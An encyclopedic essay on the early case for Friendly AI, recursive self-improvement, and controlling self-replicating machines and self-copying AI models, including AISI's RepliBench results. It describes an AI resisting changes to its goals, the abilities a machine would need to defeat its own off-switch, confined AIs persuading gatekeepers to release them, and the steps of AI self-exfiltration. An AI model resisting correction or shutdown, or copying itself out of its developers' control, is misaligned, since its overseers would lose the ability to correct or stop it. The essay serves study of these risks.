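# Verified goals before self-improvement or self-replication: the early case for Friendly AI and the human stop button

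## What Friendly AI, self-improvement and self-replication meant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, introduced the term "Friendly AI" around 2000. It means an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. The capital F marks it as a technical term. Yudkowsky developed the idea at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit he co-founded in 2000, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and others in his circle worried about machines that could keep changing or spreading after their makers had stopped working on them.

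Early advocates of Friendly AI argued that nobody should start a system that can improve or copy itself without human help until they have established what goals it will pursue and that those goals will survive its changes to itself. The second requirement is unusual. Engineers have always checked what a machine does, but a machine that rewrites itself may soon differ from the one they checked.

### Improving and copying

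A seed AI is an AI that can understand its own program and rewrite it to become more capable. None existed in 2001, when SIAI's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?*, described an imaginary one that works in a car factory and has a single fixed goal, painting cars green. If the factory switches to red cars, an ordinary robot only needs a new setting. The seed AI resists the change because it can predict that its future self would paint cars red, which is a loss by its present goal. An "infantlike" AI could not resist very effectively. It seemed fairly easy to avoid the problem by having the AI treat its goals from the start as guesses that its programmers may correct, but they would have to build this in before the AI was able to object.

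Self-improvement is recursive when each gain makes the system better at producing the next. Much self-improvement is not recursive. For example, an optimising compiler, a program that turns source code into fast machine code, can compile its own source to produce a faster compiler. Compiling the source again brings no further gain, because the faster compiler applies the same rules as the slow one, only more quickly.

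A simple sum shows the difference. Suppose the first improvement has size 1 and each unit of improvement makes *k* further units possible. The total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … For the compiler, *k* is 0 and the total stays at 1. If *k* is 0.5 the total levels off at 2, and if *k* is 0.9, at 10. Once *k* reaches 1, the total grows without limit, or until hardware or physics stops it. Nobody around 2000 had measured anything like *k* for a real AI. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who in 2010 still found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur".

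The sum also leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. If a round takes a year, people can watch and argue about it. A hard takeoff is a rise from modest ability to far beyond human ability within weeks, days or hours. For example, an AI might program like a competent engineer one Monday and by the next have redesigned itself beyond its makers' understanding. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) told designers to assume a hard takeoff, for two independent reasons. The first was engineering caution. To be conservative, someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, but the engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. The second was that he thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome.

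A self-replicating system makes working copies of itself without human help, which is a different ability from self-improvement. In 1988 the Morris worm, which a Cornell graduate student had released, spread across the early internet and clogged thousands of computers, but its copies were no more capable than the original. EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, revised its own rules of thumb for making discoveries but did not spread. Yudkowsky cites it as an early case of a piece of a program that "cheats" by assigning itself a high value.

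Self-improvement and self-replication can occur separately, and they create different problems for whoever is in charge. A system that only copies itself has one fixed design to study, but switching off one copy leaves all the others running. A single system that improves itself may have only one switch, but a check on today's version may not hold for next week's. A seed AI that spread over the internet would pose both problems. Physical replicators had their own literature and rules, the Foresight Guidelines, which came from people working on nanotechnology.

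### What counted as Friendly

Yudkowsky applied the term "Friendly AI" to AIs advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and to everything beyond that point. He therefore ruled out designs that rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since they might work well for a while and then fail as the AI grows. His example is a traffic controller. A perfectly Friendly one would send cars down whichever side of the road actually causes fewer accidents, and if people asked it to run a solar system instead, it would do that in a Friendly way too.

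A contrasting example is an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then an unproved conjecture in mathematics. It converts the whole solar system into computing hardware to do so and wipes out humanity in the process. That AI did what it was told, so "Friendly" cannot mean obeying the letter of a request.

Yudkowsky summarized Friendliness for human listeners as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but warned that this summary would be no use to an AI. In his working model, volition-based Friendliness, an AI would not do to people what they do not want, and would try to fulfil what they ask for. Most of the book is about other problems, though. He separated getting a particular decision right (Friendship content) from building an AI that can learn what is right (acquisition) and from building one that wants to learn it (structure). He guessed that acquisition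 was the hardest in absolute terms, but any builder of a capable AI would have to solve it anyway, whereas structure was a problem peculiar to Friendly AI. Programmers were almost certain to make mistakes about content, and an AI that wanted to learn could repair them, but *What is Friendly AI?* warns that "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

### From Good to the Singularity Institute

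The idea of runaway machine intelligence is much older than SIAI. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it. Good also offered no test for docility that anyone could run beforehand.

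Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, took up Good's argument in 1993 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He used the word Singularity for the point at which minds greater than human take over the course of events and our old models stop working. He expected humans to have the means to create such minds within thirty years, and he doubted that confinement or built-in rules would make them safe. He argued that a confined machine that thought a million times faster than its guards would sooner or later give them helpful advice that also allowed it to escape. He also argued that rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine less able than rivals without them, so human competition would favour the rivals.

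Transhumanists, who want technology to carry people past their biological limits, discussed these ideas in the 1990s on a mailing list called Extropians. Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, when he was a teenager. His early programme, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), listed the technologies and efforts needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to carry out the work. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he posted it to Extropians and two other lists on 1 January 2000. The first message on SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), a list about superintelligent AI and threats to human survival, followed on 6 February. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Atkins) founded SIAI on 27 July.

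Timelines gives the institute's purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". That wording comes from a tax return, which is filed after the year it covers, so it may be a little later than the founding. MIRI now describes the original goal as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

The book began as a digression. In September 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he was taking a bit of time off from a longer paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, to write a small one on Friendly AI. Eight months later the small one ran to 740 kilobytes, against 360 for all the rest. He announced it to the list on 18 April 2001 as a draft for open commentary, under the heading *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. The table of contents in that message already includes a section on controlled ascent, the proposal that a self-improving AI pause until its programmers have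 caught up. Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* followed on 15 June, when Yudkowsky was 21. With it came the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI, a set of recommendations to developers, including design features they might need early so as not to get stuck with an unworkable architecture. (Timelines dates the Guidelines a day earlier.)

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

The founder of Friendly AI at first wanted to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, as he recounts in a series of essays from September 2008. *My Childhood Death Spiral* describes how, as a teenager, he took it as obvious that superintelligence would bring "supermorality" with it. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs the argument he had for this by 1997. If life has no meaning, he argued, every outcome has a utility of zero, so only the possibility that life has meaning can affect which action to choose.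 Since humans had failed for millennia to find that meaning, he concluded that they should build a superintelligence that could, and do it before somebody built weapons with nanotechnology.

The arithmetic is correct, but he assumed without noticing that whatever logic compels every mind must be the same thing people refer to when they call an action right. If a superintelligence can have coherent goals that have nothing to do with what people call right, the argument fails.

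Yudkowsky began to have doubts in 2000, when he considered that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes this episode. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, would presumably have had that preference. Yudkowsky therefore began to work out how to write a fallback morality into an AI, which required him to think about morality in technical detail. By his account in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Friendly AI was at this stage a contingency plan added to his old strategy. He gave up on a crash programme in open-source AI, but he still meant to start coding as soon as there was money.

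In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says that the general notion of an optimisation process, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes, finally changed his mind. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and then invented a third example for a science fiction story, a physical effect that forced a chosen outcome to happen. The third example helped him see what all three had in common. An optimisation process has a model that links actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes, and the ranking can be anything. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run".

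He wrote this account six years or more after the events, about a former self he plainly enjoyed scolding. He admits that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years, and that he can't stand to reread his old work. The book is better evidence of what he thought in 2001, and he sounds more alarmed there than "contingency plan" suggests, writing that the future of humanity was at stake. The record does support what he says about haste, however. By the dates in Timelines, SIAI had launched Flare, a programming language to help build a superhuman AI, within six weeks of version 1.0. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes an early forecast from the institute that put transhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

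Yudkowsky came to the strict rule late. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates his reversal to late 2002 and gives the only policy that he says could have saved him while he was still ignorant: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He recalls that his advice in 2001 was weaker: if you don't know whether one design is Friendly, you ought to prefer another that you know is. That advice expressed a preference between designs, but didn't require anyone to stop if no safe design existed.

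### Not building, not starting, not releasing

"Proceed" is a vague word, and people who argued about the thesis often failed to distinguish three prohibitions. *Do not build* forbids making the system while the problem of its goals is unsolved. *Do not start* allows people to build it but not to run it. *Do not release* allows them to run it in confinement, but not to give it a way to act on the outside world. Each later prohibition gives checkers more to examine. They have only a design before the system is built, but they have code before it is started, and can also watch how it behaves before it is released. Waiting longer is also more dangerous, and Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner is an argument that waiting until release is too late. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2002 by playing a confined AI in two staged conversations, and the volunteer gatekeeper let him out both times.

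The early texts mainly argue against starting unsupervised self-improvement before an AI's goals are verified. An immature AI could still run, because Yudkowsky expected programmers to teach it by talking to it. The book therefore ties its demands to stages of development. By the time an AI can resist changes to its goals, it needs to regard those goals as open to correction. Companies that seriously thought their AI might one day surpass humans were to add each structural safeguard one step before it became necessary. SIAI, which openly intended to build a seed AI, was to work two or more steps ahead. Yudkowsky did not think any commercial system of April 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, and he did not ask anyone to stop building them.

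Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, understood the position as a ban on building. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he summarized it as working out an extremely robust solution before making a powerful AI. He objected that people who study Friendliness without a concrete design will miss important things and will probably finish after somebody else has built the AI. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied as if the ban were on launching. He argued that if you launch only what you know to be Friendly, leaving out the Friendliness cannot get you to a launch faster. Both could be right, because they were discussing different rules. Legg's objection about concrete designs doesn't apply to a rule that allows building and forbids only switching the AI on, but his objection about rivals applies to either rule, since a team that waits can still lose to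 one that doesn't.

Yudkowsky's reply to Legg again made the distinction between an AI and its Friendliness less clear. He said that "Do the right thing" is the AI, and that Friendliness is not a module one adds to it. On this view, developers would not be able to finish the machine first and check its goals afterward.

A later essay, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that even if the technical problem had turned out to be easy, no small team could have become confident enough of that to justify launching the AI. A cautious team would never have launched, which makes the project pointless, and a team that did launch would have been reckless. This is a strong objection to SIAI's plan to build the first seed AI itself, but it doesn't refute the rule that goals must be verified before self-improvement or self-replication. If anything, it makes that rule harder to satisfy.

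## Why self-replicating machines were not to run uncontrolled

People worried about runaway copying well before anyone wrote about Friendly AI. Their argument is simpler than the one for Friendly AI because the machine needs no intelligence or goals. If a machine copies itself and its copies do the same, they may soon outnumber anything people can send against them.

### The arithmetic of doubling

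The standard example comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), by K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who wanted to build machines from individual molecules. He called a tiny machine that builds structures atom by atom an "assembler". His replicator is an assembler with everything it needs to copy itself: a tape of instructions, a tape reader, equipment for processing chemicals and a simple computer. In a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), Drexler estimates that the parts contain under 150 million atoms, but assumes a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

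Each machine takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy, and the copies build too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is enough for 36 doublings, which turn one machine into 2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736, or about 69 billion. If only the original machine did the building, it would make 36 copies in that time.

Sixty-nine billion of these machines would still be easy to overlook, because they would weigh about 1.4 milligrams altogether if they consisted mostly of carbon. After another 30 doublings, which would take a little over eight hours, they would weigh about one and a half tonnes.

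Because the population grows by doubling, there is very little time to stop it. Suppose the machines are about to use up their supplies. Five doublings earlier, or 83 minutes for Drexler's machine, the population was only 3% of that size. An operator who waits for clear evidence of trouble may have no time left to act. Stopping most of the machines doesn't help much either. If someone destroys 99% of them, the survivors restore the old number in under two hours. A stop signal that fails on one machine in a billion would leave about 69 running out of 69 billion, and those would restore the full population in a little over eight hours.

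The effect of stopping self-replicating machines late depends on their doubling time. *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* describes a simple machine that takes about 28 hours to copy itself and would need 60 generations, or 69 days, to reach 10¹⁸ machines. Stopping these machines three hours late would leave about 8% more of them, while the same delay with Drexler's replicators would multiply their number by almost 1,800.

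Drexler described a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, which would have to stop doubling when the chemicals ran out. He was more worried about replicators that could feed themselves outdoors. He imagined artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the grey goo problem. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle also quote, he concluded: "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers."

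### A factory that copies itself on the Moon

NASA had already looked at much larger replicators, and mainly saw them as an opportunity. In 1979 one of its working groups considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that this would take an ordinary factory 6,000 years and a self-copying one less than 20. The leaders of a NASA summer study the next year still preferred to avoid the subject because it was controversial. Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, visited and insisted that somebody examine it, and four participants broke away to form their own team. Robert Freitas was one of the four, so he is partly describing events he took part in.

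*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) includes a design for a lunar factory that copies itself. It starts as a "seed" of 100 tons, very roughly what four Apollo missions could carry to the Moon, and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across beneath a canopy of solar cells. Robots melt lunar soil into paving slabs for the floor and dig up more soil for raw material. One section of the factory extracts chemical elements, another turns them into parts, and a third assembles the parts into machines. In a working year, the seed makes 100 tons of its own components, enough for one copy. This takes two calendar years because the factory stands idle during the long lunar nights.

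If each factory builds its own copy, the time *T* in working years to reach *N* factories is

*T* = 1 + log₂ *N*

After *T* working years there are *N* = 2^(*T*−1) factories, where the 1 is the year the seed needs to set itself up. Each factory produces 100 tons a year, so 512 factories produce 51,200 tons a year after ten working years, and 524,288 produce about 52 million after twenty. (The text gives output as 100 log₂ *N*, but this must be a slip, since the table beside it uses 100 × *N*.) Growth is faster if all the factories work together on each new one, because the new factory can start helping sooner. The time to reach *N* factories is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* years. The population multiplies by about 2.7 each working year and reaches 12,367 after ten.

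The main engineering difficulty was closure, the team's term for a factory's ability to make every part it contains. They thought full closure was possible in principle, but the last few per cent would be very expensive. They therefore suggested that it might be better to make 90 to 95% on the Moon and ship the rest from Earth as "vitamins". The likely vitamins were microelectronics and ball bearings, which are light but hard to make. The team proposed this to save money, but it later became a safety measure, because a factory that needs vitamins can't reproduce without the people who send them.

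### The "unpluggability problem"

The team admitted that they had little time to study the implications of their machines. They were fairly relaxed about controlling the large factories. Each factory could carry a count of the generations still allowed and stop copying itself at zero. Controllers on Earth could also send a signal to cut the main power supply, which is an obvious thing to switch off because the factory distributes power from a central source, unlike a living thing, which produces energy in every cell.

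The team was less confident about smaller replicators, weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons, which might be difficult to stop once they had started multiplying. One idea was to build predator machines to take the replicators apart. The team argued that even a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population, as long as destruction was much faster than copying. But if each predator can dismantle only a fixed number of machines a day, this works only while there are still few replicators. The team thought it would be easier to design limits into the replicators from the start.

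They saw another problem besides growth in numbers, which was that a population of replicators can change. If one machine neglected its other work to copy itself, and its copies did the same, they would soon make up most of the population, even if nobody intended it. The designers might have checked the first machine thoroughly and still know little about its distant descendants.

The team also discussed the common reassurance that people can always pull the plug, and gave two reasons to doubt it. One was dependence: they asked whether Americans could really switch off all their computers, or the Social Security Administration. The other was that a machine might learn to stop people from switching it off. They therefore asked what the simplest machine would be that could discover a disabling device inside itself and get round it. They reached no firm conclusion, but thought it would need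 at least four abilities:

- to form new concepts
- to inspect itself
- to write its own programs
- to rebuild or rewire itself, especially if the "plug" is a piece of hardware

A machine without one of these probably couldn't prevent its own shutdown. The team left open whether a machine with all four could.

This list is a problem for anyone who wants a factory to run for years without human help, because such a factory has to repair itself. A machine that can analyse and replace its own components may also be able to rewire a safety device. The team therefore doubted that permanently wired-in rules would hold. They thought it nearly impossible to guarantee that an intelligent replicator would behave well. They hoped, without offering evidence, that people could teach it right from wrong and that it would then follow its morals more faithfully than humans follow theirs. They also said that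 people should study how to keep such machines beneficial before using them widely, but NASA never funded a follow-up.

### The Foresight Guidelines

Drexler and others at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, began trying to write rules at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Their precedent was the guidelines on recombinant DNA that American biologists had adopted in the 1970s. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, recounts that the participants were still debating whether their draft was ready when, in April 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy published his call to relinquish such research. They put a revised version online for public comment soon afterwards, and Jacobstein's sixth version followed in April 2006.

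The most important rule, as Freitas and Merkle give it, is "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." It allows replicators in a factory or laboratory, as long as they could not copy themselves if they got out. Yudkowsky thought such rules were easier to check than Friendliness.

According to the 2006 version, an autonomous replicator must contain the machinery to build a device like itself, the instructions for doing so, and whatever it needs to read them. A designer can therefore make a replicator safer by leaving out one of these.

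In the broadcast architecture, a central computer holds the instructions for replication and transmits them step by step to the machines, which carry out each step as it arrives. The machines have the arms and tools to make copies but don't store the instructions, so copying stops when the transmission ends. Encrypting the broadcast makes it harder for anyone else to take control of the machines.

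In the vitamin architecture, the machine needs a fuel or ingredient that doesn't exist in nature. It may contain a complete set of instructions, but outside the factory it soon runs out of this substance, which it can't make itself. The guidelines also suggest termination dates, records of what each system has copied, and control signals that pass through the whole device so that its parts can't work separately.

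Another rule deals with mutation. If a machine does carry its own blueprint, the designer should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole thing. Without encryption, a small error might change the length of one arm and leave everything else intact. The altered machine might still work, pass on the change and, if it happened to copy itself faster, come to dominate. With suitable encryption, the same error produces a copy that doesn't work, so natural selection can't improve the machines. But encryption doesn't stop machines from perfectly copying a bad design.

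Built-in dependence on a broadcast has a large advantage over a stop button, because a machine that loses the broadcast stops copying itself, even if nobody knows it has drifted out of range. With a stop button, an operator has to notice the problem in time and reach every copy, since any machine that misses the signal carries on. This is why one failure in a billion was so serious in Drexler's example.

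Broadcast control fails if the operator doesn't notice a problem and keeps transmitting. Even after the broadcast ends, the existing machines remain and may continue to do damage unless they also need the signal for their other work. Someone could also deliberately remove the machines' dependence on the signal. The NASA team had considered selling "mule" factories, which can manufacture goods but lack something they need to reproduce, and foresaw a black market in kits that would let them reproduce. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most such controls. For those cases he suggests monitoring and an artificial "immune system", though the immune system would probably require building more replicators.

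### Rules for machines nobody could build

An obvious objection to the guidelines was that they regulated assemblers, which nobody in 1999 could build. Some people also doubted that a dangerous one was possible. Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, points out that even bacteria are not self-sufficient, because they depend on the food web around them. The simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly. He suspects a basic trade-off between speed and the ability to live anywhere. Perhaps no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms can even copy itself in practice.

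If Szabo is right about the trade-off, Drexler's replication time of 1,000 seconds may be realistic in a bottle of prepared chemicals but far too short in a field. This is a good reason to doubt the most frightening timetables. The trade-off is less reassuring if the replicator eats plants and animals, because such a replicator could live off the food web as bacteria do.

Drexler later gave up much of the original scenario. In a 2004 paper, which Freitas and Merkle quote, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. A small factory could contain many tiny fabricators that do nothing once removed. Grey goo would have to combine five things in one tiny package: movement, a protective shell, a full set of blueprints, a way to digest random chemicals, and the ability to build. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the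 technology's risks, concluded that this would never happen by accident.

Supporters of the guidelines replied that somebody might still build a dangerous self-replicating machine on purpose. The laws of physics don't seem to forbid it, and hobbyists had already released plenty of computer viruses with little idea of how they worked. Phoenix and Drexler still wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. Merkle had similarly argued in *Unbounding the Future*, a book on the Foresight Institute's website, that systems that can copy themselves should be regulated, while those that can't should raise no more than normal concerns.

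The objection shows that the rules were not urgent, and it undermines the warning about accidents. But if manufacturers have no use for a replicator that can live in the wild, they lose almost nothing by accepting the central rule, which is not to build one. The physicist Freeman Dyson found the guidelines "a bit too cautious", but noted that people could relax them later, as biologists had done with theirs.

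### Software that copies itself

In 2000 Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on foraging replicators made of nonbiological hardware. He exempted software simulations, which he regarded as essential preparation. Yet software is much easier to copy than any physical machine, because copying a program requires no raw materials and no separate blueprint.

Self-replicating software needs computers to run on. The Morris worm could run on ordinary machines of its day, but a large AI model needs expensive hardware that somebody has to pay for or break into. The model's doubling time therefore depends mostly on how long each copy takes to obtain the next computer, which could take far longer than copying the file.

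The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well AI models can do the separate parts of this job. Its RepliBench tests, from 2025, cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. The tasks include buying time from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates to 18 December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations:

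| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Best model from early 2023 | under 5% |
| Two leading models by summer 2025 | over 60% |

The top models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble copying themselves and keeping their access. The tasks were simplified and run in controlled environments. In the real world, a model would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing, and AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to manage it. But those models are more than a year old and the scores were still rising, so AISI's judgment is weak evidence about what the best models can do at the end of 2026. A model with high scores also wouldn't necessarily try to copy itself unasked.

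A replicator can spread even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose that a model has a 60% chance of passing each of the four stages and that the stages are independent. Its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. But it may get more than one attempt. The population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before someone shuts it down, and dies out if the average is below one. With ten attempts at 13% each, the average is 1.3. These figures are only an illustration, and a single clumsy attempt might alert people and prevent the other nine.

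The arithmetic therefore applies to software, but the safeguards apply less well. Encrypting the blueprint against copying errors would achieve little, since computers already copy files almost perfectly and anyone who wants a different model can deliberately retrain one. Dependence on outside instructions has a closer equivalent in models whose weights stay on a company's own servers, because users depend on those servers and the company can shut them down. A company that publishes the weights gives up that control. AISI notes that developers also can't patch weaknesses in such a model once they no longer host it.

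Even a model with unpublished weights may be harder to contain than a nanomachine. The broadcast architecture works because an assembler without instructions cannot obtain them on its own. An AI agent can already write programs, one of the four abilities on the NASA team's list, and RepliBench tests, among other abilities, whether an agent can obtain a model's weights.

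## The argument for settling an AI's goals before it can improve itself

Self-replicating machines can do harm through sheer numbers, even if they have no goals at all. The argument for Friendly AI is about what a machine pursues, and it needs more assumptions. SIAI's researchers scattered these over many texts. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who advised the institute, complained in a 2010 essay on the website of IEET, a futurist think tank, that he had never seen a clear logical version and had to construct one himself. The argument has four main premises:

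1. Once an AI can improve itself, its abilities may grow fast and with little warning.
2. Good goals do not come with intelligence by default.
3. A capable AI will protect whatever goals it already has.
4. The first serious failure may be beyond repair.

According to this argument, programmers must settle an AI's goals before it can start improving itself rapidly. They could wait if its growth were slow enough for them to correct it as it developed, if intelligence brought good goals with it, if a capable AI let them change its goals, or if they could recover from the first failure and learn from it.

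Premises 1 and 4 are only claims about what may happen. Goertzel was attacking a stronger claim, which he called SIAI's "Scary Idea", that building advanced AI without a provably safe design is *highly likely* to end the human race against its will. The stronger claim is a reason not to build such systems at all, rather than just to be careful. Readers of Goertzel's blog had been telling him they hoped his own AI project would fail, and one compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust.

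### When takeoff becomes possible

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that the threshold for a hard takeoff depends on how much computing power the system has and how well it can rewrite its own code. Neither is connected to how much the system has learned about Friendliness. Programmers therefore can't assume they will have finished teaching an AI by the time it can take off.

He also thought that slow progress in AI research would make this worse, because the longer researchers take, the more computing power they will have when they succeed. A clumsy program on very fast hardware might reach the threshold while it is still fairly stupid. Once it had made its own code more efficient, it would become far more intelligent than an efficient program on a slower machine, and would do so faster.

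Yudkowsky imagined a program with a goal system that people had designed. Goals and abilities are less separate in today's AI models, because companies train the same model both to write code and to behave well. But nothing guarantees that the model's behaviour improves as fast as its coding.

How fast an AI would improve after the threshold depends on how much its present ability helps it make the next improvement. A simple model is

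d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵏ

Here *I* is the AI's intelligence, *c* sets the overall speed, and *k* measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into growth. (This *k* is an exponent, unlike the *k* in the earlier sum about compilers.) If *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 1 per year, the solution is *I* = [1 + (1 − *k*)*t*]^(1/(1−*k*)), or *eᵗ* when *k* is exactly 1. This gives:

| | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
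|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4 |
| *k* = 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.4 |
| *k* = 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | infinite |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the last figure means the model breaks down and some limit outside it applies. The first column is more useful for judging how much warning people would get. After six months the highest figure is only 14% above the lowest. Nobody can measure intelligence that precisely, so nobody could tell which curve they were on. With *k* = 1.5, the first doubling takes seven months, the second five months, the tenth nine days and the twentieth seven hours.

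In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom expected something like the bottom row. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary, he argued that the effort going into improving an AI would rise steeply once the AI itself supplied most of it, while "recalcitrance", the difficulty of further improvement, would probably fall. If effort in the model is proportional to *I*, then *k* is 1 when the difficulty stays constant, 0.5 when it grows with the square root of *I*, and 1.5 when it shrinks at the same rate. The discussion in *Superintelligence 6* includes the objection that the effort going into all kinds of projects rises all the time without any explosion, and that Bostrom gave no numbers to show why AI should be different.

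The model also assumes that each improvement takes effect instantly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the "generation time", the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. This makes infinite growth harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, but growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if *k* is 1.5 and the AI can use its improvements only once every three months, *I* is about 18 after two years instead of infinite, and about 1,700 after three years.

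The first nuclear reactor shows how generation time can determine whether people have time to react. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes how Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite in 1942 until each neutron produced, on average, 1.0006 new ones. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this beforehand, but someone who kept adding uranium to see what happened might have had no time to react. Yudkowsky's point was that nobody understands self-improvement as well as Fermi understood neutrons, though he did not claim that an AI would behave like a reactor.

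### Why growth might be slower

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. He argued the point with Yudkowsky in blog posts in late 2008, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to build better tools, keeps them secret, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

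Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, decades before most people had them. If anyone could have started a runaway process, it should have been Engelbart, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

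Yudkowsky replied that a competitor's advantage depends on how quickly its output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools made his team somewhat more productive but did not change their brains, whereas an AI could improve the mind doing the research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he added that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken for the previous step, so large gains in intelligence need not become drastically harder to find. Hanson still did not see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

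Yudkowsky had a point that AI could remove a limit that held Engelbart back, but Hanson's view that progress comes from thousands of small insights fits the history of AI since 2008 rather well. That history has depended more on a large research community and enormous amounts of hardware than on a small team with a few deep ideas. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson also expected fast change, with the world economy eventually doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. In that case the whole economy would speed up together, and no single AI would be able to decide everyone's future.

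A different objection is that thinking faster does not make the rest of the world go faster. In *What about the Singularity?*, Benjamin Kuipers imagines that his lab builds a human-level AI around noon one Friday and leaves the computers running over the weekend. Electronic components are a million to a hundred million times faster than the brain's. Even at the lower figure, the AI would have had time for nearly 8,000 years of human thought by nine on Monday morning. But Kuipers notes that the brain does far more things at once than any computer, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

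The AI might also need experience that takes a long time to acquire. Bill Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and a superintelligence. Applying intelligence well takes many fine judgments, which people learn only by seeing how things turn out, and this takes them decades. Copies of an AI could collect experience in parallel and study what people have already written, but they would still have to wait for the results of a long experiment.

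In 2003, Goertzel was less relaxed than Hibbard. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff" and admitted that this wasn't much reassurance. By 2010 he thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path there to be somewhat gradual. This is mainly an objection to the words "with little warning", since people would have seen the takeoff coming even if growth after that point was very fast.

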